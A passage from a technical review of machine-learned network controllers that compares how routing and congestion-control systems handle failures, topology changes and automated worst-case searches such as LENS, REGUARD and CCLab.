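The failure test removed up to eight links and left the traffic unchanged, with 20 variants of each topology for each number of failures. Enero's MLU rose much as DEFO's did, although DEFO, an optimizer, had three minutes for each case and could split a demand over several paths, which Enero could not. Enero's performance is partly due to its search program. On three unfamiliar topologies with no failures, the search program alone found a lower MLU than the RL policy alone, but was much slower. The two combined did better than either.

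Enero trained its policy on three topologies. On 74 topologies, including these three, it came close to DEFO on most but did poorly on a few. In the four where it did worst, the average link lies on 7 to 12% of all shortest paths, compared with 3 to 5% in the training networks, so traffic crowds onto the same links. Another 18 were rings, stars or lines, where every method tied because there was nothing to optimize. As a safeguard, Enero starts from the routes of OSPF, a standard routing protocol, and keeps them if the policy cannot lower the MLU. This check uses calculated loads, so it works only if the topology and traffic data are correct.

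### Failed links

In *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing*, Perry, Frujeri and colleagues (2023) tested DOTE on recorded traffic from Microsoft's wide-area network and from two research networks, Abilene in the United States and GEANT in Europe. DOTE's neural network takes the last 12 traffic matrices and outputs the share of traffic to send through each tunnel in the next interval. It has no input for the state of the links, so it cannot respond to a failure. Instead, a fixed rule makes each source drop its failed tunnels and scale up its shares on the others in proportion. For example, if the first of three tunnels fails, shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

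This rule can be far from optimal. When the four-switch network runs at its optimum of 75%, switch 1 sends 1.5 of its 4 units through switch 3, and switch 2 sends 0.5 of its 2 units through switch 1. If the link from 3 to 4 fails, switch 1 moves all 4 of its units to the direct link. Switch 2 was not using any tunnel that failed, so it keeps sending 0.5 units through switch 1. The link from 1 to 4 then has to carry 4.5 units, but its capacity is 4. The MLU is 112.5%, although it would be 100% if switch 2 also sent everything directly.

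Perry and colleagues tested the rule on 1,700 randomly chosen failure cases on Microsoft's network. DOTE usually had a lower MLU than a system that forecasts the traffic and then optimizes for the forecast, even when that system knew in advance which links would fail. The researchers concluded that forecast errors did more harm than the failures. The result is mainly evidence about forecasting, because DOTE's model made its decisions as if every link were working. Traffic also drifted over time, but after four weeks without retraining, the model's average result on Abilene and GEANT was still within a few percent of the optimum.

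TEAL takes link capacities as an input, so it treats a failed link as one with zero capacity and recomputes the traffic shares in about a second. *TEAL* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) measured the percentage of demand that the network could carry, and counted the traffic lost while a controller was still computing. With one or two links down on Google's 12-node B4 network, TEAL carried 2.4 to 5.1% more than a scheme that holds capacity in reserve for failures, but did no better than ordinary optimizers.

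Xu and colleagues then removed 50, 100 and 200 links from a network of 1,739 nodes. TEAL carried 6 to 8% more demand than the best alternative, which uses an optimizer for the largest 10% of demands and sends the rest by the shortest path. Most of this advantage came from speed, since the alternative took 191 seconds to recompute. In a test without failures that ignored computing time, the two performed about equally on this network. The researchers had recorded the traffic on Microsoft's network and assigned it to random pairs of nodes in this one.

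Xu and colleagues also warned that TEAL achieves near-optimal results by essentially "overfitting" to the topology, capacities and demands of one network. They expected to retrain it for lasting changes, such as new nodes or links, and retraining takes 6 to 10 hours. Their evidence therefore supports using TEAL during temporary failures, but not when the network grows.

### A production network over four weeks

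The best evidence on network growth comes from the HARP experiments of AlQiam and colleagues, who had four weeks of data from a large private network with several tens of nodes and several hundred links. They divided the data into 78 periods, starting a new one whenever the set of working nodes changed, the operator added a link, or traffic began to enter or leave at different nodes. By the last period, 20% of the tunnels were new and 8% of the original ones had disappeared.

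Capacities changed even more often, because maintenance or a fault may remove only some of the circuits that make up a link. In one of the longest periods, 40% of the links changed capacity, and the network had over 250 different combinations of link capacities. Over the whole record, 80% of links changed capacity at least once, and 20% were completely down at some point. Tests that only remove whole links therefore omit many of the capacity changes that occur in a real network.

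HARP computes its shares with four modules:

1. A GNN takes the nodes, links and capacities and produces a list of numbers that describes each link.
2. A set transformer, a neural network that ignores the order of its inputs, combines the descriptions of a tunnel's links into a description of the tunnel.
3. A small neural network takes this description and the demand, and makes a first guess at the tunnel's share.
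4. A recurrent adjustment unit revises the shares over 3 to 14 rounds. In each round, the program calculates the load on every link and finds the busiest link of each tunnel. The unit receives that link's utilization, its description, the demand and the MLU of the whole network, and outputs a correction.

A tunnel's share of traffic should fall if its busiest link is also the busiest in the network, and can rise otherwise. HARP uses the same four modules for every link and tunnel, so it needed only 21,000 parameters on this network, compared with a million for DOTE.

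Suppose the capacity of the link from switch 3 to switch 4 falls from 2 units to 1 while the four-switch network is running at 75%. The link still carries 1.5 units, so it now runs at 150%. The adjustment unit should reduce the share that goes through switch 3 and increase the direct share from switch 1. Moving 0.5 units brings the damaged link down to 100% and the link from 1 to 4 up to 88%. Further rounds can bring all three links into switch 4 to the optimum of 86%. DOTE would keep its old shares, and its fallback rule would not apply because no tunnel has failed completely. Its MLU would stay at 150%, 1.75 times the optimum.

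For their hardest test, AlQiam and colleagues trained HARP on the first three periods, used the next three to choose the best version, and ran it without retraining on more than 20,000 snapshots from the other 72. Its MLU was less than 1.11 times the optimum in 98% of them. An operator will care most about the remaining 2%, roughly 400 snapshots, the worst of which reached 1.86 times the optimum. Variety in the training data reduced the worst cases. Versions trained on a single period stayed under 1.12 times the optimum in 95% of snapshots, but the weakest version reached 2.33 times the optimum in its worst snapshot.

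AlQiam and colleagues ran the failure tests on other networks. On GEANT, they trained all three controllers with every link working, then tested them on every possible single-link failure with every traffic matrix in the test set. On KDL, a map with 754 nodes and synthetic traffic, they cut the capacity of one random link at a time by 50 to 90%.

| Test | HARP | DOTE | TEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEANT, one link fails: cases within 10% of the optimum | At least 99.9% | 63% | 50% |
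| KDL, one link loses capacity: score at the 75th percentile | Below 1.09 (as in every case) | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| Production network, capacities vary within three separate periods | Worst scores 1.13, 1.02 and 1.07 | Median scores 1.12, 2.12 and 2.79 | Training did not converge |

The 99.9th percentile of HARP's scores on GEANT was 1.09 and the worst was 1.17. On Abilene, a smaller network, the worst was 1.33.

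The comparison is not entirely fair to the older controllers, because AlQiam and colleagues had to adapt both. DOTE's strength is forecasting, which it did not need here because it received the current traffic matrix. TEAL was built mainly to maximize the traffic carried, and its code lacks the final step that relieves overloaded links when the aim is a low MLU. TEAL also sometimes left traffic on failed links, so they added DOTE's fallback rule. The figures for TEAL may therefore understate what it can do at its original task. DOTE's poor results with changing capacities are more informative, since they follow directly from its design.

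HARP's success depends heavily on its adjustment unit. When AlQiam and colleagues removed it, the median score in one of the longest periods worsened from 1.01 to 1.56, even with the fallback rule in place. A GNN lets a controller accept a changed network, but HARP also had to calculate the actual loads repeatedly to produce good answers here.

In most of these tests, HARP was given the exact traffic. AlQiam and colleagues also trained a version on forecasts and compared it with an optimizer that received the same forecasts. With their best forecasting method, HARP's median score was 1.02 and the optimizer's was 1.08. The optimizer finds the best split for a slightly wrong forecast, whereas they suggest that HARP learns to allow for the errors.

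### Geminet and the price of a link

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geminet*, found that training HARP on KDL took more than the 80 GiB of memory on their graphics processor. They argue that a much simpler controller can follow changes in topology.

Their starting point is gradient descent, which improves a solution by small steps in the direction that lowers the MLU fastest. Let D be a demand and r the share of it that one tunnel carries. If the tunnel crosses the busiest link in the network, and that link has capacity c, the MLU changes with r at the rate

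D / c

If the tunnel does not cross that link, the rate is zero. Calculating the step therefore takes only four numbers: the utilization of the tunnel's busiest link, that link's capacity, the demand and the MLU. Every network has these numbers, so a model that learns to turn them into corrections needs no separate input for the network map. Liu and colleagues point out that HARP's adjustment unit already works this way, and they use the same idea without the GNN and the transformer.

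Geminet also adjusts links instead of tunnels. It gives each link e a price λ_e, which optimization theory calls a dual variable and which should rise with congestion. A tunnel costs the sum of the prices of its links. If tunnel p costs C_p, its share is

r_p = exp(−C_p) / Σ exp(−C_q), summed over all tunnels q for the same demand

If two tunnels cost 1 and 2, they get 73% and 27% of the traffic. If congestion then adds 2 to the price of a link on the cheaper tunnel, the shares swap. In each round, the program calculates the load F_e that the current shares put on each link, and a small neural network g updates the price:

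new λ_e = λ_e + g(F_e, c_e, MLU, λ_e)

where c_e is the link's capacity. After a fixed number of rounds, between 3 and 10, the prices determine the final shares.

Networks have far fewer links than tunnels. With four tunnels for each pair of nodes, KDL has about 2.27 million tunnels but only 1,790 links. This change alone saved 19 to 26% of the training memory on large networks. Dropping HARP's other modules saved much more, and Geminet trained on KDL with less than 10 GiB of memory.

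The theory behind Geminet's dual variables is weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. When the dual variables are optimal, an optimal split uses only the tunnels with the lowest sum of dual variables for each demand. But some splits among tunnels with equally low sums are not optimal, although Liu and colleagues state that all of them are. In the four-switch network, the optimal dual variables are equal on the three links into switch 4 and zero elsewhere, so all tunnels have the same sum. Sending everything directly is then one of the permitted splits, yet its MLU is 100% instead of 75%. Geminet can still work because Liu and colleagues trained the whole program on its final result, and slightly unequal dual variables can produce the right shares. The evidence that they do is experimental, and Liu and colleagues do not prove that the rounds converge.

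The model takes up about 2 kilobytes, enough for roughly 500 parameters. That is 2.6% of HARP's size and 0.04% of DOTE's on GEANT.

AlQiam and colleagues' production data are not public, so Liu and colleagues built a substitute from GEANT, in which nodes and links are added and removed and capacities vary. They used recorded traffic where they had it and generated the rest. They also tested SaTE, a 2025 controller for satellite networks, whose topology changes constantly. SaTE uses three GNNs, which process the topology, the links of each path and the paths of each demand.

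| Score on the changing version of GEANT | Geminet | HARP | SaTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| Median | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| 99th percentile | 1.28 | 1.33 | 2.46 |

Geminet and HARP perform about equally well and SaTE clearly worse, so a GNN that accepts any topology does not by itself ensure good splits. HARP's median here is 1.11, roughly the score it stayed under in 98% of snapshots on the production network. A controller's score therefore depends heavily on the test, and one production network is not enough to predict what a typical operator would get.

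Adapting to topology also has a drawback when traffic is hard to forecast. On a small data-centre network with fixed capacities, DOTE and a related controller did better than both Geminet and HARP because they learn to compute shares directly from past traffic. Their advantage disappeared when capacities changed. With forecast traffic on the changing version of GEANT, Geminet had a lower average than HARP, but its worst cases were worse with one of the two forecasting methods. Liu and colleagues explain that a link's load is the sum of many demands, so forecasting errors usually cancel out, but when they are all in the same direction, the link's price is badly wrong.

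### Moving to another network

HARP and Geminet can run on any network without modification, but not necessarily well. Liu and colleagues trained both controllers on GEANT, which has 22 nodes, and tested them on a data-centre network with 8 nodes and on Cogentco, a wide-area network with 197. Both did noticeably worse than on networks like GEANT. The results were similar when they trained the controllers on Cogentco and tested them on the two smaller networks. Neither controller was consistently better than the other.

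Geminet's decline is the more surprising of the two, since its neural networks never receive a map. A likely reason is that their inputs take different values in a larger network, where more demands share each link and tunnels are longer. Some combinations of load and price may therefore have been rare or absent in training. The model may also need more rounds than it has. Liu and colleagues recommend a short period of further training after a drastic change and expect the small model to adapt quickly, but they have not tested this. They also have no numerical measure of how different a network must be before a controller needs further training.

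The good results on 136 unfamiliar topologies in 2019 may not conflict with this, because those topologies were about as densely connected as the training network, and the baseline was a simple rule that an optimizer might also have beaten by a wide margin. Enero's results fit better with Geminet's, because Enero did worst where traffic was concentrated on fewer links than in training.

An operator who adds a few routers can therefore expect a controller like HARP to keep working, at least for several weeks. The operator has no similar basis for expecting a model trained on another company's network to work.

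### Correct reports and unresponsive traffic

In all of these experiments, the controller received correct information about what had changed. Perry and colleagues assumed that each source identifies its failed tunnels, and Almasan and colleagues treated detecting changes as outside the scope of their work on Enero. HARP and Geminet received the true capacities. Xu and colleagues counted the time TEAL took to compute new shares, but a real network also needs time to detect a failure and install new rules on its switches.

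A wrong report would affect these controllers differently. Suppose a false report lists the link from switch 3 to switch 4 at half its real capacity. A controller that responds perfectly to the report will move traffic away, raising utilization of the other two links into switch 4 from 75% to 86%. DOTE would not respond to the report and would keep them at 75%. But if the link really loses half its capacity and nobody reports it, both controllers leave it at 150%. Replay with correct inputs does not measure the damage from a false report or a missing one.

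Recorded traffic also does not react to the controller. In a live network, many senders slow down when packets are lost and speed up again when a new route has room, so the controller's choice changes the demand it measures next. In the GEANT failure test, the traffic matrices came from a network with its links intact, so they contain none of these reactions.

These experiments also include no sensor networks. A wide-area link usually has a known capacity, even after a partial failure, but the quality of a radio link drifts and the controller can only estimate it.

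Finally, the researchers could test only a small fraction of the possible failures. GEANT has 36 links, so AlQiam and colleagues could test the failure of each one. But there are 630 ways to lose two links and 7,140 ways to lose three, and each can coincide with any pattern of traffic. Random samples give a fair estimate of how often a controller performs badly, but they can easily miss the rare combinations of failures and traffic that do the most damage.

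## Automated searches for the worst network conditions

Suppose a controller splits traffic almost perfectly, except in one interval out of 10,000, when it leaves half the traffic without a route. Its average loss is 0.005%, which would hardly show in a benchmark. But if each interval lasts five minutes, the controller fails about once every 35 days.

An automated search looks for the network conditions under which a controller performs worst. A program proposes conditions, runs the controller under them, measures how far the result falls short of a reference, and uses that measurement to choose the next conditions. In several recent systems, this program is a learning agent that is rewarded for making the controller fail.

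### Why random tests miss the worst cases

*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a rare failure in demand pinning, a hand-written method that Microsoft uses on its wide-area network. Demand pinning sends every demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path, then optimizes the routes of the larger demands.

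In the example, the links from node 1 to node 2 and from node 2 to node 3 can each carry 100 units. A longer route from node 1 to node 3, through nodes 4 and 5, can carry 50. Node 1 has 50 units to send to node 3 and 100 to node 2, and node 2 has 100 to send to node 3. The best routing sends the 50 units along the longer route and carries all 250 units. With a threshold of 50, demand pinning sends those 50 units along the short path through node 2, where they use half the capacity of both links, and the network carries only 150 units.

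If the smallest demand were 51 units, it would exceed the threshold and the loss would disappear. If a tester draws each of the three demands at random between 0 and 100, only about one set of demands in 1,500 comes within 20 units of the worst loss. The 12-node B4 network has 132 demands, and if a failure there requires ten particular demands to lie in the top tenth of their range, one random demand matrix in ten billion will trigger it.

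Namyar and colleagues' tool, MetaOpt, describes both demand pinning and the best routing as mathematical constraints. Without sampling, an optimizer then searches for the traffic that maximizes the difference between them. On a map of the Cogentco network, this difference reached 33.9% of the network's total link capacity. It hardly changed when the researchers restricted the search to realistic traffic matrices, in which few pairs of nodes communicate. The traffic MetaOpt found also showed that demand pinning did badly when small demands took long paths, and a version that pins only demands with short paths reduced the difference by a factor of 12.5.

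MetaOpt needs an exact mathematical description of the method under test, which is rarely practical for a controller with a large neural network. In *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (2024), Namyar, Schapira and colleagues relaxed this requirement with a later tool that models only some of the components. They used it to find conditions in which a learned traffic-engineering system performed six times worse than the optimum.

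### A search over traffic matrices

LENS needs no model of the controller. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, designed it as a black-box tool for controllers that run behind a remote interface. It trains an RL agent whose state is the current traffic matrix and whose action changes several demands at once. The reward is the gap

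R(I) = Q_OPT(I) − Q_LLM(I)

where I is the traffic matrix, Q_OPT is the traffic an optimizer can carry and Q_LLM is the traffic the controller carries. The agent stores past edits and their rewards and trains on them repeatedly, so it can learn which kinds of edit tend to widen the gap.

Plain RL often found roughly the right pattern of large and small demands but not the exact values, because a new edit could undo an earlier improvement. LENS therefore works in stages. After each stage it calculates an importance score for every field i of the input, here every demand:

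importance of i = R(I) − average of R(I with other values for field i)

LENS then freezes the fields with high scores and continues the search over the rest. In the five-node example, the worst gap is 100 units. Changing the demand from node 1 to node 3 from 50 to 10, 30 or 70 reduces the gap to 20, 60 or 0, an average of about 27, so this demand has a score of 73. Changing the demand from node 1 to node 2 from 100 to 20, 60 or 90 reduces the gap to 50, 60 or 90, for a score of 33. LENS would therefore freeze the demand from node 1 to node 3 first. With the same search budget, searching in stages found gaps 50 to 1,000% larger than plain RL.

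The search takes a lot of computation because each reward requires one call to the controller and one run of the optimizer. Alizadeh and colleagues reduced this computation by measuring the gap only every few edits. Measuring it every fourth edit made the search 2.8 times faster, but the gap it found was 13% smaller.

An unrestricted agent may also propose traffic that no network would produce. To prevent this, the operator can set limits. After every edit, LENS then projects the traffic matrix, which means replacing it with the nearest matrix within those limits. If the limit for a demand is 60 and the agent proposes 75, LENS lowers it to 60 and continues the search from there. Other projections set demands between distant nodes to zero, or keep only a fixed number of the largest demands.

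Alizadeh and colleagues tested the controller from *LMTE*, which passes an encoded traffic history to a pretrained language model, and the GNN-based TEAL. They trained both on 20,000 synthetic matrices for B4, and each scored above 99.5% on unseen matrices.

| Controller | Gap with no limits on traffic | Gap within limits from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| LMTE | 57.5% of total link capacity | 15.4% |
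| TEAL | 64.7% | 9.4% |

These percentages understate the share of traffic lost. Every unit of traffic uses capacity on at least one link, so a network cannot carry more traffic than its total link capacity. A gap of 57.5% of capacity is therefore at least 57.5% of the traffic the optimizer could carry, and usually more. In the five-node example, the gap of 100 units is 29% of total link capacity but 40% of the traffic the optimizer could carry.

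The second column is more relevant to an operator, but its limits are loose. They cap each demand at the largest in the training data, and the sum of all demands at the largest total. A matrix in which a few pairs of nodes send the maximum and the rest send nothing can satisfy both limits and still look nothing like the training matrices. Those came from a gravity model, which makes each demand proportional to the sizes of its source and destination, so almost every pair exchanges some traffic. Alizadeh and colleagues point out that real wide-area traffic is often sparse. The high test scores therefore show that the controllers learned to handle traffic from one generator, and the search shows that this guarantees little about their performance on other traffic.

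Testing a controller on recorded traffic takes less computation than a search. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) compared DOTE with a method that ignores past traffic, using 100 later matrices from the same network. The two reached a similar MLU on randomly chosen matrices, but DOTE did worse on the matrices that differed most from its training data. Recorded matrices are closer to traffic the network could plausibly carry than those found by a search, but they reveal only the failures that the recorded traffic causes.

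LENS is not guaranteed to find the worst case. The best evidence that it searches thoroughly comes from demand pinning, for which MetaOpt can calculate the true maximum gap. LENS eventually reached that maximum, while the best of three simpler methods (random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing) found a gap less than one seventh as large in the same time. No such check exists for LMTE or TEAL, so their true worst cases may be worse than the table shows. Alizadeh and colleagues tested only the B4 network and left larger ones for later work.

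The search also changes every demand freely, which no ordinary attacker can do. Someone who controls a few hosts can add traffic from those hosts but cannot reduce traffic from other hosts. The gaps in the table therefore do not measure what such an attacker could achieve. To estimate that, a tester could hold all other demands fixed from the start and let the agent edit only the attacker's.

### Searches over changing conditions

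LENS tested traffic engineering with every link working, so it did not look for combinations of traffic and link failures. Few other automated searches target routing in SDNs, and fewer still target sensor networks. Most test congestion control or video streaming, where the controller chooses the picture quality. Their results are evidence of how learned network controllers in general fail when conditions change from moment to moment, but the size of a loss in congestion control does not predict the size of a loss in routing.

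Each test condition is a sequence, such as a link's capacity in each half-second of a minute. Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, searched for conditions in which a protocol performs badly even though it is possible to perform well. *CC-Fuzz* (2022) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most damaging sequences, combines them and changes them slightly at random.

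Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, applied a similar search to 17 hand-written congestion controllers in the Linux kernel, running the real code over an emulated link. They found conditions that noticeably hurt each controller's performance, and one search exposed a kernel bug that made a sender stop transmitting and wait for a timeout. Since hand-written controllers also fail under some conditions, finding such conditions for a learned controller does not by itself show that learning made it fragile.

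The same experiments revealed two problems with measuring such failures. First, timing varies slightly between emulated runs, so the sequence that scores highest in a search has often benefited from luck and scores lower when repeated. Ahmed and colleagues therefore reserved the last tenth of their computing time to retest the highest-scoring sequences. Second, results depend on the reference controller used for comparison. When they searched for weaknesses in BBR, Google's congestion controller, with throughput and delay weighted equally, they found a large gap with only 6 of the 16 other controllers as the reference. Using any of the other ten would make BBR look much more robust.

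### Regret over scenarios

REGUARD, the system that Hè, Jin and Apostolaki proposed in place of formal verification, uses several references at once. It calls a sequence of network conditions a scenario, e. If J(π; e) is the expected discounted reward of controller π in that scenario, the regret is

R(e) = max J(π′; e) − J(π; e)

where the maximum is over a set Π of reference controllers π′. The search then looks for

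e* = the scenario in E with the largest R(e)

where E is the set of scenarios the operator considers possible, for example those with packet loss below a certain level. This is a two-level problem, because the program has to find the best reference for each scenario before it can compare scenarios.

Maximizing regret keeps the search from just cutting the link, because every reference would then do badly too. AdvNet also maximizes the gap to a reference, but it uses only one reference at a time. Hè and colleagues inaccurately include it among earlier searches that look only for low rewards.

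They also prove a bound on the result. Let ẽ be the scenario the search returns. Let ε be the most by which the search can miss the highest measurable regret, and let δ be the shortfall of the reference actually used, in the true worst scenario. Then

R(ẽ) ≥ max R(e) − ε − δ

The proof starts from the fact that a weak reference sets a lower standard, so measured regret never exceeds true regret. The scenario returned has a measured regret at most ε below the highest available, and therefore at most ε below the measured regret in the true worst scenario, which is itself at most δ below the true worst regret. If the worst regret is 0.70, the search misses by at most 0.05 and the reference falls short by 0.10, the scenario found has a true regret of at least 0.55.

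In practice nobody knows ε, because RL does not guarantee how close it gets to the best solution. The meaning of δ depends on which controllers Π contains. For congestion control, the references are BBR and two older algorithms, Cubic and NewReno. If Π contains only these three, picking the best of them makes δ zero, but regret then does not measure how much better a fourth controller could have done. If Π contains every possible controller, δ is unknown. An operator can still conclude from the theorem that the worst case is at least as bad as the regret the search measures, because the controller really can suffer that loss.

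Hè and colleagues searched for the worst conditions for three RL controllers and report losses of 43 to 64% of achievable performance. Sage, a congestion controller, lost 63.8% in these conditions, compared with 1.7% on ordinary recorded and live traces and 40.7% in randomly generated scenarios. Park, which assigns jobs to servers, lost 43.5%, compared with 0.3% on ordinary workloads. For the video controller Pensieve, they give the detailed results on a logarithmic scale, and these correspond to a gap about seven times as large as in random scenarios.

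The scenarios also show what each controller does wrong. In one, the capacity of Sage's link dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second, and Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11. This was a reasonable first reaction, but Sage then took more than nine seconds to bring the window back to half its earlier size, while BBR took 50 milliseconds. Pensieve kept requesting high-quality video over links that could barely carry the lowest quality.

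Park's mistake is the closest to a routing error, because Park spreads jobs over servers much as a TE controller spreads traffic over paths. In the scenarios that REGUARD found, Park sent 76% of jobs to a single slow server, although at least one fast server was idle for 98% of its decisions. On ordinary workloads, that slow server received less than 6% of jobs, so a test on recorded workloads would have shown only a mild form of this bias.

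### Runtime guards

Each of these failures comes with an example of better behaviour, because at least one reference did well under the same conditions. REGUARD uses these examples to build a runtime guard:

1. It compares the controller with the successful reference at each step of a damaging scenario, and marks the states in which the controller went wrong.
2. It labels each of these states "back off" or "push harder", depending on whether the controller was too aggressive or too cautious. If the comparison is unclear, the label is "abstain".
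3. It learns short rules that predict the label from the controller's measurements. The thresholds are percentiles of those measurements on ordinary traces.
4. In service, it checks the rules before every action. If one matches, the guard moves the action by a small fixed amount or rules out some of the options. If none matches, the controller's decision stands.

One rule for Sage applies just after a burst of packet loss. If the loss measurements are in their top 5%, the delay is in its lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in its lowest tenth, the guard makes Sage send faster. A low delay means that no queue has built up, so the loss does not justify such a slow rate.

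The first set of rules reduced the gap in the most damaging scenarios by 85% for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park. It also reduced the small gap on ordinary traces by 19 to 36%. Further training the controllers on the same kinds of scenario instead increased the gap on ordinary traces, by up to 24% for Pensieve, up to 81% for Park and about fifteenfold for Sage. Training changes weights that the neural network uses for every input, so training it to send faster after packet loss also changes what it does under normal conditions, whereas a guard leaves the weights unchanged.

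The rules could reduce losses in known scenarios just by fitting those scenarios. Hè and colleagues therefore ran the search again on the protected controller, added the new failures to the data, learned a new set of rules, and repeated this for three rounds. The average gap the search could find for Sage fell from 63.8% to 15.3%, then to 3.8%, where it stayed. This is much better evidence than a test on old scenarios, but every round used the same search method, and another method might find failures that this one misses. The rules helped less in some scenarios from other tools. In those from Indago, which predicts failures with a separate model, they removed 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's.

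Unlike the queue-limit guard of Bilal and colleagues, REGUARD's rules come with no proof. But they address lost performance, which a queue limit does not, and they don't require equations describing the network. Both methods depend on accurate measurements. An attacker who can falsify the loss and delay readings could trigger REGUARD's "push harder" rule when the link is congested, or keep the rule from applying when it would help Sage.

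The checks are fast enough for the controllers in these tests. Sage has 10 milliseconds for each decision. It used about 41% of that time without the guard and 48 to 50% with it.

### Bounded changes to signals and bandwidth

REGUARD compares each learned controller with the best of several alternatives, but it does not search for conditions that damage the hand-written ones. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a separate attacking agent for each controller, learned or hand-written. The learned controllers were Orca and Canopy, the version of Orca that Yang and colleagues trained with a verifier.

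An early version of the agent was trained to both lower throughput and raise delay, which made the results hard to interpret. A sender that slows down loses throughput but also shortens the queue, so the result may be a different trade-off between the two rather than worse performance. The final agent was therefore trained to minimize utilization, the share of available bandwidth that the sender uses, with a penalty whenever the queueing delay fell below its normal level.

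In the first set of tests, the agent could alter one measurement, the lowest round-trip time observed so far, by up to 5% or 50% in either direction. All four controllers use it to estimate the delay without a queue. With changes of up to 5%, BBR lost 4.5 percentage points of utilization and the others lost less than one. With changes of up to 50%, Canopy lost 3 points, Orca 8, the hand-written Vegas 11 and BBR 15. Vegas's delay also fell slightly, so part of its loss may still be a compromise between speed and delay. Chen and colleagues treat these tests as a measure of sensitivity rather than a realistic attack, because the attacker would need access to the sender's own measurements.

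In the second set, the measurements were accurate and the agent varied the link's capacity between 1 and 96 megabits per second. Without further limits, it kept jumping between the two extremes, which would hurt any controller. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the average change between steps to 48 megabits per second over a short window. They kept the most damaging sequence for each of six controllers and ran all six controllers on every sequence. As a baseline, they used random sequences within the same limits.

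By this measure, the learned controllers did better than the hand-written ones. In their worst sequences, Canopy lost 7 percentage points compared with the random baseline and Orca lost 12. The hand-written controllers lost 17 (Vegas), 18 (Illinois), 19 (Cubic) and 30 (LP). LP's loss is partly by design, since it is meant for background transfers and slows down at the first sign of a queue.

Chen and colleagues first suspected that the learned controllers owed this to smoother behaviour, but Orca and Canopy changed their congestion windows far more sharply than the others. In the example the researchers examined, Orca's changes seemed to follow the available bandwidth more closely. LP reacted to queues left over from earlier drops in capacity and stayed slow after the bandwidth returned.

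The searches were not equally successful, however. For four of the six controllers, the most damaging sequence was one an agent had designed for a different controller. LP used 75% of the bandwidth on the sequence aimed at it but 56% on the one aimed at Canopy, where its delay was also above the required minimum. The agent trained against LP had therefore missed a permitted sequence that was 19 points worse. A small loss may mean that the controller is robust or that the search was poor, so the 5-point difference between Orca and Vegas is not strong evidence that one is more robust than the other.

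### Why the two sets of results seem to conflict

Hè and colleagues found that a learned congestion controller can lose almost two thirds of the achievable performance, while Chen and colleagues found that learned controllers lose less than hand-written ones. Both findings can be true because the two groups tested different controllers under different conditions and measured losses differently.

The learned controllers responded differently to changes in bandwidth, the situation that mattered most. Orca and Canopy, which only rescale the window that an ordinary algorithm computes, followed these changes quickly. Sage's main fault was a slow recovery. It learned its policy from records of other congestion controllers, and its model decides the sending behaviour directly.

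The searches also varied different network conditions. The REGUARD search could change packet loss, delay and bandwidth, while the CCLab agent could change only bandwidth. In one of Sage's most striking failures, it delivered 94% less than BBR on a fast link that occasionally lost packets. The CCLab agent could not have found this failure even if its tests had included Sage. Those tests also left out BBR, which coped best in the Sage examples.

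The choice of baseline matters most when comparing these results. Hè and colleagues subtracted Sage's score from the best score of three alternatives in the same scenario. Chen and colleagues subtracted each controller's utilization from that controller's average utilization on random sequences. Chen and colleagues' results can also be converted into regret, the gap between a controller and the best of the six on the same sequence, because all six controllers ran on the same six sequences. The last column below gives each controller's largest regret on any one sequence.

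| Controller | Type | Largest loss against random sequences (points) | Largest regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 7 | 8 |
| Orca | Learned | 12 | 10 |
| Illinois | Hand-written | 18 | 11 |
| Cubic | Hand-written | 19 | 15 |
| LP | Hand-written | 30 | 34 |
| Vegas | Hand-written | 17 | 42 |

The learned controllers still do better, but Orca's lead over Illinois shrinks from 6 points to less than one. Much of Illinois's loss was unavoidable, because the other controllers also did badly on the same sequences. Orca's largest regret came on the sequence designed for it, where it used 85% of the bandwidth. Cubic and Illinois both used more than 95% on that sequence and had shorter queues. REGUARD looks for this kind of avoidable failure, which appears here in the data of the study that favours learned controllers. The regret column ignores delay, which is unfair to Vegas and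 LP because both give up some throughput to keep queues short.

The AdvNet searches found damaging conditions for every hand-written controller in the Linux kernel, and any single controller will have some regret against the best of several others, so the result for Sage does not show that hand-written controllers are safer. A fair comparison would run the same search, with the same limits and computing time, on Sage, Orca, Canopy, BBR and Cubic, and score each against the best of the rest. Neither study did this. The evidence supports testing the particular controller an operator is considering, and gives little reason to trust or reject it because it is learned.

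### Training on the conditions a search finds

Automated searches can also find conditions to train controllers on. *Automatic Curriculum Generation for Learning Adaptation in Networking* (2022) introduced Genet, which looks for conditions where a learned controller performs much worse than a simple rule-based one and trains the controller on them. The rationale is that the controller can learn from these conditions, but not from ones where every method fails. Genet improved RL controllers in three networking tasks, both in conditions like those in training and in new ones.

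Chen and colleagues retrained Orca on a mixture of ordinary sequences and sequences from their attacking agent. When each training sequence had a 20% chance of being adversarial, Orca's utilization on the sequence that had degraded its performance rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, and its delay fell from 62 to 58 milliseconds. Canopy, which had already been trained for robustness, reached 86.7% utilization on that sequence. Retraining hardly changed Orca's utilization on ordinary traces, but it raised the average queueing delay on the synthetic ones from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

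The right mixture was hard to find. These are the results for other proportions:

| Chance of an adversarial sequence | Utilization on random sequences | Utilization on the adversarial sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original Orca) | 96% | 85% |
| 10% | 82% | 80% |
| 20% | 91% | 92% |
| 50% | 70% | 89% |
| 80% | 34% | 90% |
| 100% | 34% | 57% |

Retraining with a 10% chance made Orca worse on both adversarial and random sequences. With 80%, Orca handled the adversarial sequence well but used only a third of the bandwidth on random ones. At 20%, utilization on random sequences was 91% in these results and 95% in the main experiment, so repeated training runs may differ by several points. Sage also performed much worse on ordinary traces after further training. An operator who retrains a controller on difficult conditions needs to repeat all the ordinary tests afterwards.

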